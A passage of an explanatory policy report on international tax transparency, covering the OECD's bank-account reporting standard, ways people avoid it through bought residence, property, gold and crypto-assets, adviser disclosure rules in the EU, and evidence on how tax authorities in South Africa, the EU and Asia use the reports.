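In October 2018 the OECD published a list of high-risk programmes, after examining more than 100. It considered a programme high-risk if the buyer would pay less than 10% tax on income from foreign financial assets and didn't have to spend at least 90 days a year in the country. The tax rate matters because a buyer who claims to live in a high-tax country may be taxed there. The first list covered programmes in 21 jurisdictions, including Dominica, Malta, Cyprus, Panama and the United Arab Emirates.

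The OECD expects banks to take the list into account when they decide whether to doubt a self-certification. It suggests asking the customer:

- whether she obtained her residence rights through an investment programme;
- whether she has residence rights in any other country;
- whether she spent more than 90 days in any other country in the past year;
- where she filed income tax returns for the past year.

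The bank must resolve its doubts, and the questions are a recommended way to do so. The question about tax returns is probably the most useful, because the bank can ask for a copy. A woman who lied about her residence could also lie in answer to all four questions, but she would then find it hard to claim in a German court that she had misunderstood the form.

The bank also has to notice a reason to ask questions. A bought passport looks like any other, although a banker might ask about it if a citizen of Dominica was born in Munich and speaks to him in German. The government that sold the passport is in a much better position because it has her application, her previous passport and her old address. If it told the German tax office about the sale, Germany could look into her foreign accounts without relying on a Swiss bank to notice the connection.

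### Malta's passports

The European Commission objected to the sale of EU citizenship for broader reasons. Malta offered citizenship to foreigners who paid €750,000 after a year of residence, or €600,000 after three years, and who also bought or rented a home and gave €10,000 to a charity. Applicants could meet the residence requirement while spending very little time on the island. A Maltese passport also gives its holder the right to live in the 26 other EU countries, so Malta was in effect selling access to them too.

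The Commission sued, and on 29 April 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Malta, although the court's Advocate General had advised dismissing the case. The court accepted that each member state decides who its citizens are, but held that a state can't grant citizenship in exchange for fixed payments or investments. It reasoned that EU citizenship depends on solidarity and good faith between a state and its citizens, and on trust between member states. Malta changed its law that summer.

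The ruling makes little difference to the CRS. It concerns citizenship, while banks report by tax residence, and it does not affect residence programmes, including Malta's own. It also does not bind countries such as Dominica or Panama, so people can still buy citizenship or residence papers to show a bank, usually for less than Malta charged.

### Making advisers report the schemes

Few people work out such arrangements without an adviser. In March 2018 the OECD published model rules that require advisers to tell tax authorities about schemes for avoiding the CRS. The aim was to deter advisers from marketing the schemes, according to International Tax Review's *Will mandatory disclosures end CRS avoidance?*

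Under the model rules, advisers have to report an arrangement if it is reasonable to conclude that it is designed or marketed to get round the CRS, or has that effect. They must also report offshore structures that conceal who owns a passive entity. The duty falls on promoters, who design or sell the scheme, and on service providers who help to carry it out and could reasonably be expected to know what it is for. They have 30 days to report. Promoters also had to report schemes they had already set up since October 2014 for accounts of $1 million or more. The tax authority that receives a report can pass it on to the country where the client lives.

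In May 2018 the EU adopted its own version, known as DAC6, as an amendment to its directive on cooperation between tax authorities. DAC6 covers cross-border corporate tax planning as well as CRS avoidance, and lists "hallmarks", features that make an arrangement reportable. Hallmark D1 covers arrangements that undermine CRS reporting, such as moving money into a product that works like a bank account but legally isn't one. Hallmark D2 covers chains of companies or trusts that hide the real owner. Some other hallmarks apply only if a tax advantage is one of the arrangement's main benefits, but D1 and D2 don't require this.

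In June 2026 the Commission proposed narrower rules. The proposal needs a unanimous vote of the member states, which would have until the end of 2027 to put this part into national law.

| | OECD model rules | DAC6 today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes covered | CRS avoidance and hidden ownership | The same, and many kinds of corporate tax planning | The same, and fewer kinds of corporate tax planning |
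| Who reports | Promoters and service providers; in some cases the client | The same | The same, with a narrower exemption for professional secrecy |
| When the clock starts | When a promoter makes the scheme available, or a service provider does the work | When the scheme is available or ready, or the client takes the first step, whichever comes first | When the client takes the first step |
| Time to report | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |

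Suppose an adviser in Luxembourg begins to offer a ready-made CRS avoidance scheme on 1 March and the first client signs on 1 September. Under DAC6 the adviser must report the scheme by 31 March, before anyone has used it. Under the proposal the deadline would be 30 November, and the tax authorities would never learn of the scheme if no client signed.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) justifies the longer period by saying that reports need to be better and more complete. This makes sense for complicated company reorganisations, which may change several times before anyone carries them out, but it is harder to defend for CRS avoidance, where a report is mainly useful because it lets officials close a loophole before many people have used it.

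The other cuts matter less here. The Commission would delete the general hallmarks in category A, such as a confidentiality clause or a fee linked to the tax saved. According to *Less Red Tape, Same Transparency?* (Vlasceanu and Valério, 2026), these hallmarks account for up to 35% of all DAC6 reports and mostly catch arrangements with a low tax risk. A scheme for hiding a Zurich account would still fall under category D. The proposal also exempts most arrangements of multinational groups subject to the 15% global minimum tax, but this exemption does not affect private savers.

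### Lawyers and professional secrecy

DAC6 let each member state exempt advisers from reporting if this would breach their professional secrecy, within limits set by national law. Several states extended the exemption to accountants, notaries or tax consultants. To prevent schemes from going unreported, the directive required an exempt adviser to tell any other advisers involved that the duty to report now fell on them. If there were no others, it fell on the client.

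Belgian bar associations challenged the rule that lawyers must tell a client's other advisers about the duty to report. A lawyer who writes to a client's bank about this duty reveals that the client has consulted her and what she thinks of the arrangement. In December 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that the rule violated lawyer-client confidentiality. It also found the rule unnecessary, since the bank has to report whether or not a lawyer reminds it. A lawyer still has to remind her own client of the duty to report.

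Accountants and tax advisers hoped for the same treatment, but the court refused in July 2024, in a case brought by Belgian tax lawyers. The court limited that treatment to lawyers because of their special place in the justice system, according to an article on Conventus Law, a legal news site. It also rejected the claimants' broader challenges to the directive in that judgment.

The Commission now also wants to limit the exemption from reporting to lawyers and other professionals who may represent clients in court. The CCBE (2026), which speaks for Europe's bar associations, has pressed for clearer rules that respect professional secrecy, a concern it first raised in 2018.

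The lawyers have a good argument that people need to be able to ask whether an arrangement is legal without their lawyer informing the state. But the exemption is most harmful in the cases the rules were written for. If a Munich lawyer alone designs a scheme, only the client is left to report it, and she paid for it to keep the tax office from knowing.

### Few reports and little follow-up

Accountancy Europe's *Additional points DAC consultation* (2024) mentions a view that some countries receive few DAC6 reports, partly because professional secrecy shifts the duty to report to taxpayers. Accountancy Europe also asked to see figures for each country.

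A low number of reports is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the rules deter advisers from selling CRS avoidance schemes or that advisers still sell them and don't report them. An adviser who knowingly helps clients evade tax is already breaking the law, so another reporting duty may do little to deter him. The rules probably have more effect on respectable firms that used to sell products close to the limits of the law.

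We might learn from penalties which explanation is better, but governments have hardly used them. The European Court of Auditors' *Combatting harmful tax regimes and corporate tax avoidance* (2024) reports that all five member states the auditors visited had designed penalties for advisers who failed to report, but none had applied them. The five also rarely checked the quality of the reports and made little use of them. The Irish Times' *Report criticises Ireland for not doing enough to tackle tax avoidance* (2024) notes that Ireland had never fined an adviser or accountant under the rules.

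The European Commission estimates that businesses spend up to about €340 million a year complying with DAC6, which is a lot for reports that officials seldom open. Most of that money presumably goes on reporting corporate tax planning, so protecting the CRS accounts for only part of it.

The United States introduced mandatory disclosure in 1984 for people who sold tax shelters, and extended it to taxpayers from 2000. *The Expansion and Internationalization of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, a law article, traces how governments extended the rules to more schemes and more kinds of adviser over four decades. However, Michel, Villanueva and Lorenzo (November 2026) wrote in *Indicator deep dive*, a Tax Justice Network article, that new data for the group's Corporate Tax Haven Index showed a decline in mandatory reporting.

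This finding bears on the CRS only indirectly, because the indicator measures laws about corporate tax and doesn't count reports about hidden bank accounts. According to the Tax Justice Network's *Reporting of Tax Avoidance Schemes*, it assesses whether a country's laws make companies and their advisers disclose avoidance schemes and uncertain tax positions. A country could therefore score worse while keeping its rules on CRS avoidance. Britain did something similar when it left the EU. It dropped most of DAC6 but kept the part on CRS avoidance and hidden ownership, which it replaced with the OECD's model rules in 2023.

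Michel and colleagues also warn that AI creates new problems for tax transparency. One problem might be that someone who gets a scheme from a chatbot has no adviser to report it.

### Property in Britain

Banks don't report real estate under the standard. If the Munich customer takes €2 million out of her Singapore account and buys a flat in London, Singapore's next report to Germany will show only a lower balance or a closed account. She still owes German tax on any rent, but no bank will report that rent to the tax office. She can also buy the flat through a company in the British Virgin Islands, so that her name doesn't appear in the land register.

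Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, studied whether people had avoided CRS reports by buying property. They used official records of British property purchases by foreign companies, which show where each company is registered. Some tax havens were more exposed to the CRS than others. If the CRS was driving people into property, companies from the most exposed havens should have increased their purchases relative to the rest, whereas a general rise in demand for British property would have increased purchases from both groups.

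They found a significant increase in property purchases by companies from the most exposed havens. From this they estimated that, worldwide, 24 to 27% of the money that left tax havens because of the CRS went into property. If deposits fell by 22%, as in O'Reilly and colleagues' main estimate, property would account for between 5 and 6 of those percentage points.

The increase is fairly convincing, although different havens have different clients, and something else may have affected clients of the most exposed ones in those years. The global share is much less certain. It depends on assumptions about how much money left the havens and how purchases in Britain relate to purchases everywhere else, and London attracts foreign money in a way that few cities do. *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025), the newer version, omits the figure from its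 abstract. The abstract reports that offshore investors replaced financial assets with property, and that property makes up a growing share of offshore portfolios partly because the CRS excludes it.

Other research supports the direction of the effect. *The End of Londongrad* (2025) cites several studies as evidence that anonymous wealth moved into property as tougher rules made it harder to hold financial assets anonymously.

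Even if the 24 to 27% figure is right, about three-quarters of the money went somewhere other than property. Owners brought some of it home, as in Denmark. Property is also an inconvenient place to hide money. The buyer pays purchase taxes and agents' fees, she can't sell a tenth of a flat when she needs cash, and a tax inspector can find the building because it can't be moved.

### Art, gold and freeports

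Paintings and gold bars are easier to move, and the CRS doesn't cover them either. It does cover shares in a gold fund. If an owner sells her gold and deposits the money in a bank, the bank reports the account, so gold works best for someone who doesn't need the money soon.

Many owners keep valuable goods in freeports, warehouses where they can postpone customs duty and sales tax while the goods stay inside. A painting can be sold several times without leaving the freeport.

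The best evidence of a response to bank reporting is still de Simone and colleagues' finding on the Geneva Freeport, which concerns one warehouse and an American law. Nobody seems to have a comparable estimate for the CRS, or a reliable figure for how much undeclared wealth is in art or gold. Art is an inconvenient place for most savers to put undeclared wealth, because they would have to choose well, insure the work and find a buyer later. Of these problems, gold shares only the need for insurance, so the lack of evidence about gold is more worrying.

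Money-laundering rules now cover part of this market. Since 2020, EU law has required art dealers, and freeport operators who store or trade art, to identify their customers when a transaction is worth €10,000 or more. From July 2027 a new EU regulation will apply similar checks to professional traders in gold and other precious metals, whether or not the customer pays in cash. Dealers keep the records and alert the authorities if something looks suspicious, but they don't send anyone a yearly list of their foreign customers.

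Tax officials in the EU may consult much of the information that businesses collect under these rules. But an official in Munich first has to suspect that a particular person bought gold, and guess where, which was also the difficulty with exchange on request. (AI developers could make a similar switch by buying chips instead of renting them. A company that runs its own hardware has no cloud provider to report it.)

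### Exchanging what land registers already contain

Governments have started to build an automatic exchange of information about property. India asked for work on the subject when it chaired the G20, and the OECD published a voluntary framework on 15 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Framework Guides Countries on Real Estate Tax Data Exchange* (2025). The framework centres on a new multilateral agreement modelled on the one for bank accounts.

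On 4 December 2025 a group of governments said they intended to join. Irish Revenue's *Collective engagement to exchange readily available information on immovable property* (2025) lists 25, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Brazil, South Africa and Korea. The OECD counts 26 because it includes Indonesia, which announced its plan separately, according to the tax news site RegFollower. The governments aim to join by 2029 or 2030, subject to their own procedures, but the statement doesn't commit them to a firm date. The OECD expects the first exchanges in 2029.

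The data can include a property's owner, value, transfer dates and rental income. RegFollower describes two modules, one on ownership and one on income and sales.

Once a year, countries will send only information that is "readily available" to their tax authorities, on what the OECD's *International tax compliance policies and best practices* calls an "as is" basis. Unlike the CRS, the agreement doesn't require anyone to collect new information. In *OECD’s new international real-estate transparency framework*, a page on its website, Rosemont International, which advises wealthy families, therefore expects the quality of the data to vary between countries.

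How much Germany learns about the Munich customer's property will depend on where it is and how she owns it.

| Her property | What Germany could receive |
|---|---|
| London flat in her own name | Her name and the purchase; the rent too, if she declares it in Britain |
| London flat owned by a company in the British Virgin Islands | The company's name, and hers only if British officials add it from another register |
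| Villa in a participating country that doesn't record who owns foreign companies | The company's name at most |
| Apartment in Dubai or Miami | Nothing, because neither the United Arab Emirates nor the United States has joined |

In the London company example, British officials could find her name. Since 2022, foreign companies that own land in the United Kingdom have had to register the people who ultimately control them, usually those with more than 25%. But somebody still has to connect this information to the land register and include it in the file for Germany. Many other countries have no such register of foreign companies. The buyers whom Bomare and Le Guern Herry studied used companies, so the exchange will be weakest for the purchases that the CRS seems to have encouraged.

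The modest design costs little because governments send information from land registers, which already hold a good deal of it. Governments would probably have taken much longer to join if they had needed to make estate agents or notaries investigate every foreign buyer. *Strengthening Tax Transparency on Real Estate*, a 2024 OECD report to the G20, had set out more ambitious options. One was common due diligence and reporting rules for property, much like the CRS. Another was to give tax authorities fast access to one another's registers of land and of company owners, so that a German official could look up the company behind the London flat herself.

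The EU may move faster than other jurisdictions. Its members already exchange some information on property, but only what their tax offices have on file. Under the Commission's proposal, they would also have to send what other public authorities hold, including the names of the people who own or control companies that own property. Member states would have until the end of 2029 to put this into national law.

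## What tax authorities do with the data, 2018 to 2026

A foreign bank's report deters evasion only if the account holder expects the tax office at home to use it. Many tax offices have struggled to match the reports to taxpayers, and some have done little with the ones they could match. In South Africa, the foreign income that people declared doubled, even though those who hid income that foreign banks had reported were only slightly more likely to have their tax returns corrected than similar people who declared it.

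### From an encrypted file to a taxpayer

Suppose Singapore sends Germany the report on the Munich customer's S$4,000 of interest and S$9,000 of dividends. Germany's Federal Central Tax Office decrypts the file and checks that it follows the common format. It also has to remove outdated records, because banks often correct or delete reports they sent earlier.

The office then has to find the customer among its own taxpayers. If the report contains her German tax number, a computer can do this at once. If the number is missing or wrong, officials can search by her name, address and date of birth. The European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021) describes systems that also accept near matches, such as similar spellings of an address, and staff who match difficult cases by hand.

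Officials can now compare the report with her tax return. Interest and dividends are fairly easy to compare once someone has converted the currency, but sale proceeds are harder. The two may also cover different periods. South Africa's tax year starts on 1 March, for example, while banks report by calendar year.

A taxpayer who declared less than the bank reported may have an innocent explanation. A well-run tax office therefore ranks mismatches by risk before deciding whether to write to the taxpayer, audit her or take no action.

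Tax authorities fail to match many reports to a taxpayer. The average match rate among receiving countries was about 60% in 2019 and later rose to about 80%, according to Global Forum figures that Johannesen and colleagues cite. South Africa matched only 27% of the reports in 2019, though these covered about 60% of the money in the accounts.

| Reports on South Africans' personal accounts, 2019 | Number | Share | Average balance |
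|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to a taxpayer | 289,721 | 27% | $142,000 |
| Tax number fits no taxpayer | 124,223 | 12% | $90,000 |
| No tax number | 646,374 | 61% | $31,000 |

Tax evaders might persuade their banks to leave out their tax numbers, but Johannesen and colleagues doubt that this happened much. Most banks supplied numbers for all their South African customers or for none, which looks more like a software limitation than a favor to particular customers. Accounts without numbers were also smaller, more often dormant and less often in havens. Still, an owner whose report can't be matched is equally safe whether or not the bank left out the number on purpose.

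### Declared income doubled in South Africa

Johannesen and colleagues linked the reports on about a million foreign accounts to South African tax returns and audit records. From 2012 to 2015, South Africans declared roughly $200 million a year in foreign interest, dividends and capital gains. By 2017 they were declaring about $400 million, and they stayed near that level until 2020. The banks' reports implied that the true amount was about $800 million a year.

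Banks don't report capital gains, so the researchers estimated them from the ratio of gains to dividends on tax returns. If we count only interest and dividends, the undeclared share is about 60% instead of half.

The increase came mostly from people who declared large foreign incomes. The number declaring more than $100,000 of foreign income roughly tripled between 2015 and 2017, and the number declaring between $10,000 and $100,000 grew by about 60%. There was no clear change in the number declaring less than $10,000.

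The researchers also followed people whose banks first reported them for 2016. About 2,000 of them had declared some foreign income the year before. They had been declaring roughly the right amounts and continued to do so. Another 5,000 or so had declared none. About a fifth of this group began to declare some, but the group's declared total remained far below what the banks reported.

Smaller groups whose banks started reporting one or two years later reacted similarly, so a single event in 2016 is unlikely to explain the whole increase. South Africa ran a special amnesty for undeclared foreign assets from October 2016 to August 2017, which probably contributed. But the coming bank reports gave people a good reason to use the amnesty, so the effects of the amnesty and the reporting are hard to separate.

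People on low incomes left almost 80% of their foreign income undeclared, compared with about 40% for people with the highest incomes. But more than half of all the undeclared money belonged to the top 1% of earners, because they owned so much of the assets held abroad. In Denmark, by contrast, the new declarations came mostly from people with small accounts. Johannesen and colleagues suggest that many Danes had already closed their large hidden accounts, or that Danish officials were stricter about small ones.

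### The chance of a correction

Johannesen and colleagues estimated the detection risk by comparing people who had declared foreign income with people who hadn't. The people compared were the same age, had similar incomes, and had similar amounts reported by banks in the same country. Those who hadn't declared foreign income were about 1 percentage point more likely to have their return corrected, compared with a normal rate of about 10%. The difference was close to zero for people who hid less than the median amount and nearly 5 points for the 1% who hid the most. The overall difference came entirely from people with accounts in tax havens.

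The small average conceals two larger effects that work against each other. The table shows them with rounded numbers that fit the study's estimates.

| | Declared foreign income | Declared none |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Audited | 500 | 450 |
| Corrected | 100 | 110 |
| Corrections per audit | 20% | 24% |

("Audited" includes desk checks, in which officials compare a return with other information and may ask for documents.)

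People who hid their foreign income were less likely to be audited. The researchers think this is because officials assessed risk largely from what taxpayers wrote on their own returns, and declaring foreign income attracted attention because it suggests complicated finances. Once an audit began, though, the auditor was more likely to find something wrong if the person had hidden foreign income.

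The records don't show which part of a return the auditor corrected. People who hide foreign income may also cheat on other things, so some of the extra corrections may have nothing to do with foreign accounts. The researchers checked this in two ways. Comparing the same people in different years gave a slightly smaller effect, and controlling for things such as fringe benefits and untaxed income made little difference.

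The estimates cover only people whose reports could be matched. The risk was presumably even lower for the owners of the other accounts, which held about 40% of the money.

### Why anyone complied

Hiding income pays on average as long as p(1+f) is below 1, where p is the risk of detection and f is the penalty as a multiple of the tax. If the penalty is twice the tax, even the extra 5% risk for the largest accounts brings the average cost of hiding income to only 15% of the tax owed.

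The real risk may have been higher than the difference in correction rates, since people who hid income were audited less. But even if every correction they received had been about a foreign account, p would have averaged only about 11%. Hiding income would then have been profitable unless the penalty was at least about eight times the tax. On these numbers, one would expect hardly anyone to have started declaring.

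Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen (2026) point out in *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, a summary of the study, that risk and compliance both rose with the amount of money abroad, as the theory predicts. This shows more clearly who complied than why they complied.

One likely reason is that owners didn't know p. In 2016 they could read that their banks would soon send their names to Pretoria, but not that officials would make so little use of the names. A rich person with a cautious adviser might well have assumed that detection was almost certain. If this was the main reason, compliance could fall as people learn how rarely anyone follows up. It hadn't fallen by 2020, though that was only four years later.

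The risk also builds up over time. A person who faces a 5% chance of detection every year has a 40% chance of being caught within ten years. Suppose that once caught, she pays three times the tax for every year so far and declares honestly from then on. Over the ten years, hiding would then cost her on average about 80% as much as declaring, or only about 20% as much if the yearly risk were 1%. That fits the South African pattern rather well. Someone with a large account who dislikes risk or fears prosecution would have good reason to declare if hiding cost 80% as much, while someone with a small account could still ignore the reports if it cost 20%.

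Johannesen and colleagues conclude that automatic exchange can be worthwhile for developing countries even if they audit only the largest accounts. This is a reasonable reading of the South African evidence, but it is less clear that the conclusion applies to the low-income countries still outside the CRS. South Africa's tax authority is unusually capable for a developing country, and account owners elsewhere may have less to fear from theirs.

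### Letters and warnings

Writing to taxpayers is much cheaper than auditing them. In Britain, HMRC has for years sent letters to people whose foreign income appears in the data. It typically tells them that it has information about their overseas income but doesn't give the details. This makes sense for HMRC, because someone with three undeclared accounts doesn't know which of them it has found. The letter comes with a certificate on which the person can state whether her tax affairs are in order. Professional bodies have advised clients that they don't have to sign it, since a wrong answer could be used against them. The South African tax authority also writes to taxpayers to ask for documents when it checks their returns.

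China has made more of its cases public. In March 2025, tax offices in Hubei, Shandong, Shanghai and Zhejiang announced that residents had paid back taxes on undeclared foreign income after officials contacted them. Officials said they start with a reminder, then move to an interview, a formal investigation and publicity for those who still don't pay. The offices credited tax data analysis in general, so we can't tell how many of the cases began with a CRS report. But such publicity can make people who haven't been contacted think they are more likely to be caught.

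The European Court of Auditors found that one EU country wrote to selected taxpayers about their foreign accounts and received few replies. The country had more success when it let people disclose foreign income without a late-payment penalty.

### What EU auditors found

The auditors visited Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain to see what tax offices did with information from other member states. The countries that had analysed their bank data matched 70 to 95% of it. None of the five looked further at the reports they couldn't match. Only two carried out a structured risk analysis, and two had done none at all on the data for 2015 to 2018.

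The auditors also traced 75 individual items of bank-account information. Officials had matched 55 of them to a taxpayer, and the auditors found evidence that officials had used 32 to fill in a return, work out someone's tax or carry out an audit. The sample is small and was chosen partly by risk, so 32 out of 75 isn't a reliable estimate for the whole EU. The sample does show that tax offices, even in rich countries, could match a report and then do nothing with it.

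Things seem to have improved since then. The European Commission's *evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025), which covers 2018 to 2023, found that tax offices could not match 5 to 15% of the data they received under the main types of automatic exchange. It describes the use of bank data as extensive, though not systematic. Governments still don't monitor the results properly, partly because officials combine foreign reports with domestic information and can't easily tell which led to a tax bill.

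### What the revenue figures count

According to the OECD, governments have identified at least €135 billion in additional revenue since 2009 by applying its transparency standards, including €48 billion in developing countries. Not all of this revenue came from the CRS, because the count begins eight years before the first CRS exchange and includes money from other sources, such as exchange on request.

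The Asian figures give a better idea of what the total includes. The OECD's *Tax Transparency in Asia 2025* (2025) counts tax, interest and penalties that governments reported in a survey. Of the €1.9 billion for 2024, about €1.7 billion came from requests and offshore investigations, and about €200 million came from automatic exchange and related voluntary disclosures. Bloomberg Tax's *Intergovernmental Group Calls for More Tax Info Exchange In Asia* (2024) reports a similar split for 2023, but its *Asian Countries Find $1.8 Billion From Tax Information Exchange* (2026) reports almost the reverse for 2025.

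| Asia | Total | Through automatic exchange | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €1.8 billion | €277 million | 15% |
| 2024 | €1.9 billion | About €200 million | 11% |
| 2025 | €1.6 billion | About €1.4 billion | 88% |

A large campaign in one country could produce a sevenfold jump in a year, and China's is an obvious candidate. So could a change in how a few governments classify their cases. The CRS can't have become seven times as useful in that time, so a single year's split is weak evidence of how well automatic exchange works.

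The 2025 figure of €1.4 billion is also small relative to the amount of data. According to RegFollower, Asian tax authorities received reports that year on 76 million accounts holding €4.1 trillion, so the figure comes to about €18 per account.

Counts like these can be too high or too low. Governments may include tax they would have found anyway, or tax they identify but never collect. They may also miss people who quietly begin to declare. South Africans declared an extra $200 million a year after 2017. At a tax rate of 40%, that is worth $80 million a year, much of which might never appear in a list of successful audits.

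In its evaluation, the Commission estimates the benefits of all exchange under the EU directive at about €6.8 billion a year and the costs at €646 million, a return of more than ten to one. However, €5.6 billion of the benefits comes from reports by multinational companies. Exchanging bank data and information on wages, pensions and property brings in about €1.2 billion. Reporting bank accounts costs businesses about €550 million, so the return on this part is closer to two to one. This is still worthwhile for governments, especially since they collect the tax while banks bear most of the cost.

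### Checking the banks

A tax office can only use what foreign banks send, so it depends on other governments to supervise those banks. The European Court of Auditors found that four of the five countries it examined had no register of the institutions that had to report. If a small fund sent nothing, officials in those four countries couldn't easily tell whether it had no foreign customers, didn't know about the rules or was ignoring them. Three of the five had no specific procedure for auditing the banks' reports, and none had ever fined an institution.

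The European Commission later proposed minimum penalties for all member states, but its evaluation notes that the Council did not accept them. Governments have evidently been less keen to commit to penalizing their own banks than to receive good data for their own tax offices.

Hong Kong has gone further with a new law that, according to KPMG (2026), responds to concerns the OECD raised in a peer review. The legislature passed the main part in June 2026 and amended it in November, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Inland Revenue Department's *Inland Revenue (Amendment) (Automatic Exchange of Information) Ordinance 2026* (2026) summarises the changes.

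Every reporting institution must register with the tax authority, even if it has nothing to report. Existing institutions have until 31 March 2027. A trust doesn't need to register separately if its trustee has already registered it and reports on its behalf. With a full register, officials can see who has failed to file and ask why. (A government that wanted reports from cloud companies would need a similar list of who rents out chips.)

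Institutions must also keep their records for six years after a report is due, even if they close. If a company dissolves, its former directors become responsible for the records. Otherwise the owner of a private investment company could close it and destroy the evidence before anyone asked for it.

For some offences, such as failing to carry out due diligence, the penalty will now depend on the number of accounts involved. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank skips the checks on 5,000 accounts. A flat fine of HK$10,000 would come to HK$2 per account, which is almost certainly less than the checks would have cost. A fine of HK$1,000 per account would come to HK$5 million. The tax authority can also impose some penalties itself instead of prosecuting, which should make it more willing to punish ordinary carelessness.

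The law is a good sign for peer review, which seems to have led a major financial centre to tighten its rules. An obvious weakness is that institutions decide for themselves whether they have to register, using an online questionnaire. A bank will certainly register, but a private investment company with one owner might not, and that kind of institution is also the most likely to have something to hide. Hong Kong's officials could look for such companies by comparing the register with lists of licensed fund managers and the companies they manage. The law gives them better tools for this, but Hong Kong would pay for the work and other governments would collect most of the tax.

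## Crypto-assets and electronic money, 2022 to 2027

The CRS mostly doesn't cover bitcoin, so a person can avoid a bank's report by closing a Zurich account and buying bitcoin with the money. In 2022 the OECD approved a separate standard, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF). It requires crypto exchanges and brokers to report their customers' transactions, and the first countries are due to exchange this data in 2027. Reporting largely stops once an owner moves her coins off the exchange.

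### Why the CRS missed crypto-assets

A crypto-asset is a digital token of value. A network of computers records transfers between owners in a shared ledger, usually a blockchain, so nobody needs a bank to keep track of them. The owner controls her crypto-assets with a secret key, which she can leave with an exchange or keep herself in a "wallet", which may be a program on her own device.

The CRS applies to ordinary money and to "financial assets", such as shares and bonds, in accounts at financial institutions. As the OECD explains, most crypto-assets are neither. Even those that count as financial assets may be in the owner's own wallet, or on an exchange that isn't a financial institution under the CRS. A German's €1 million in bitcoin on a foreign exchange could therefore go unreported, even though a foreign bank had to report a German's account holding only €50.

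### Who has to report

The CARF covers crypto-assets that people can use for payment or investment. These include shares issued as tokens and most stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. They also include unique tokens linked to digital art, if people trade them on a marketplace. Airline miles and restaurant vouchers that work only in a closed network generally aren't covered. If a provider isn't sure, it has to treat the asset as covered.

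A provider must report if its business includes exchanging crypto-assets for customers, either for ordinary money or other crypto-assets. The rule covers exchanges, brokers, dealers and operators of crypto cash machines, whether or not they are banks. It doesn't cover firms that only validate transactions, sell wallet software or run a noticeboard where people post offers.

Decentralised exchanges, which are programs that let users trade without a company in the middle, are harder to classify. Whoever makes a trading platform available must report if they have enough control or influence over it to check its users. According to Cayman Finance's *How will the OECD’s Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework impact your business?*, it is difficult to see how a truly decentralised exchange could be a reporting provider in any country. Many platforms described as decentralised probably have somebody in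 charge, but a tax authority would have to show who it is.

An online exchange can serve Munich from almost anywhere, so the CARF also needs rules on which country it reports to. It uses four tests, in order:

1. where the provider is resident for tax;
2. where it is incorporated, if it is a legal person or files tax returns there;
3. where it is managed;
4. where it has a regular place of business.

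The provider reports in the country where its link ranks highest, according to HMRC's *IEIM8000310*, but only a country that takes part in the CARF can relieve it of its duties elsewhere. Suppose an exchange is incorporated and tax resident in El Salvador, which hasn't committed to the CARF, and its managers work in Dubai. It would have to report in the United Arab Emirates once the rules apply there. If the managers moved to El Salvador but the exchange kept an office in Paris, it would have to report in France.

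If the provider also closed its Paris office, it could escape reporting under the OECD's rules. The OECD has confirmed that having customers in a country isn't enough to create a duty to report there. The EU's version goes further, covering providers outside the Union that serve EU residents, according to Mondaq's *The OECD Crypto Asset Reporting Framework*. It is unclear how well the EU can enforce this against a company with no staff or property in Europe, since the EU has nothing like FATCA's 30% tax.

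### Transactions instead of balances

For each user and each kind of coin, the provider adds up the year's transactions in four groups:

- purchases and sales for ordinary money, at the amount paid or received;
- exchanges of one crypto-asset for another, which it reports as a sale of the first and a purchase of the second, both at market value;
- transfers in and out, with the reason (such as a loan) if the provider knows it;
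- payments of more than $50,000 for goods or services.

The rule on payments can cover people who aren't the provider's own customers. Suppose a woman pays a car dealer $60,000 in bitcoin through a payment company that works for the dealer. If anti-money-laundering rules require the company to check her identity, it must report her as well as the dealer. This is useful because she may owe tax on a gain from disposing of the bitcoin. If the car cost $40,000, the company would treat only the dealer as its user.

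The CARF doesn't require exchanges to report year-end balances. If someone bought €1 million of bitcoin in 2020 and never sells or moves it, the exchange has no transactions to report, whereas a bank would report an idle account every year. Reporting only transactions makes sense if the aim is to tax gains when people sell, but it is less helpful to a country that taxes wealth.

On the other hand, the CARF includes purchases, which the CRS leaves out. With totals for both purchases and sales, a tax office can often estimate the profit. It may still need details from the taxpayer, because Mondaq's *The Complete Guide To Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) For 2026-27* points out that the totals don't establish what the coins cost for tax purposes. Suppose someone buys ten coins for €50,000, buys ten more for €100,000 and then sells ten for €120,000. Her profit is €70,000 if tax law treats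 the first ten as sold, and €20,000 if it treats the second ten as sold.

Crypto-asset providers identify their users more simply than banks do. Every user has to certify where she is resident for tax, and existing users have to do so within 12 months of the rules taking effect. Unlike banks, providers cannot rely on an existing customer's address or exempt existing company accounts of up to $250,000. Both compare the certificate with their anti-money-laundering records and look for the people who control passive companies, but a careful liar can get past these checks at either.

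### Following coins to a private buyer

Suppose the Munich customer opens an account at a Singapore exchange in 2027. Singapore is due to start exchanging crypto data in 2028, so Germany would receive the following.

| Month | What she does | What the report tells Germany |
|---|---|---|
| March | Buys 10 coins for €100,000 | One purchase of 10 coins for €100,000 |
| June | Moves them to her own wallet when they are worth €120,000 | One transfer out, worth €120,000, to a wallet not known to belong to a provider |
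| October | Sells them to an acquaintance for €180,000 in cash | Nothing |

Reporting stops in June. No business takes part in the October sale, so nobody reports her €80,000 profit. If the buyer lives in Vienna and later sells the coins through a Luxembourg exchange, Luxembourg will report his sale to Austria but won't report hers to Germany.

German officials would at least know that she had taken the coins off the exchange. The exchange must keep the receiving wallet's address for at least five years, and Germany can ask Singapore for that address. Unlike the requests of 2009, this request would start from an automatic report that gives Germany a name, a provider and something specific to ask about.

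With the address, officials could see on the public ledger that the coins left her wallet in October. The ledger wouldn't show the price, the buyer's name, or even whether she had sold the coins or just moved them to a second wallet, so officials would have to ask her.

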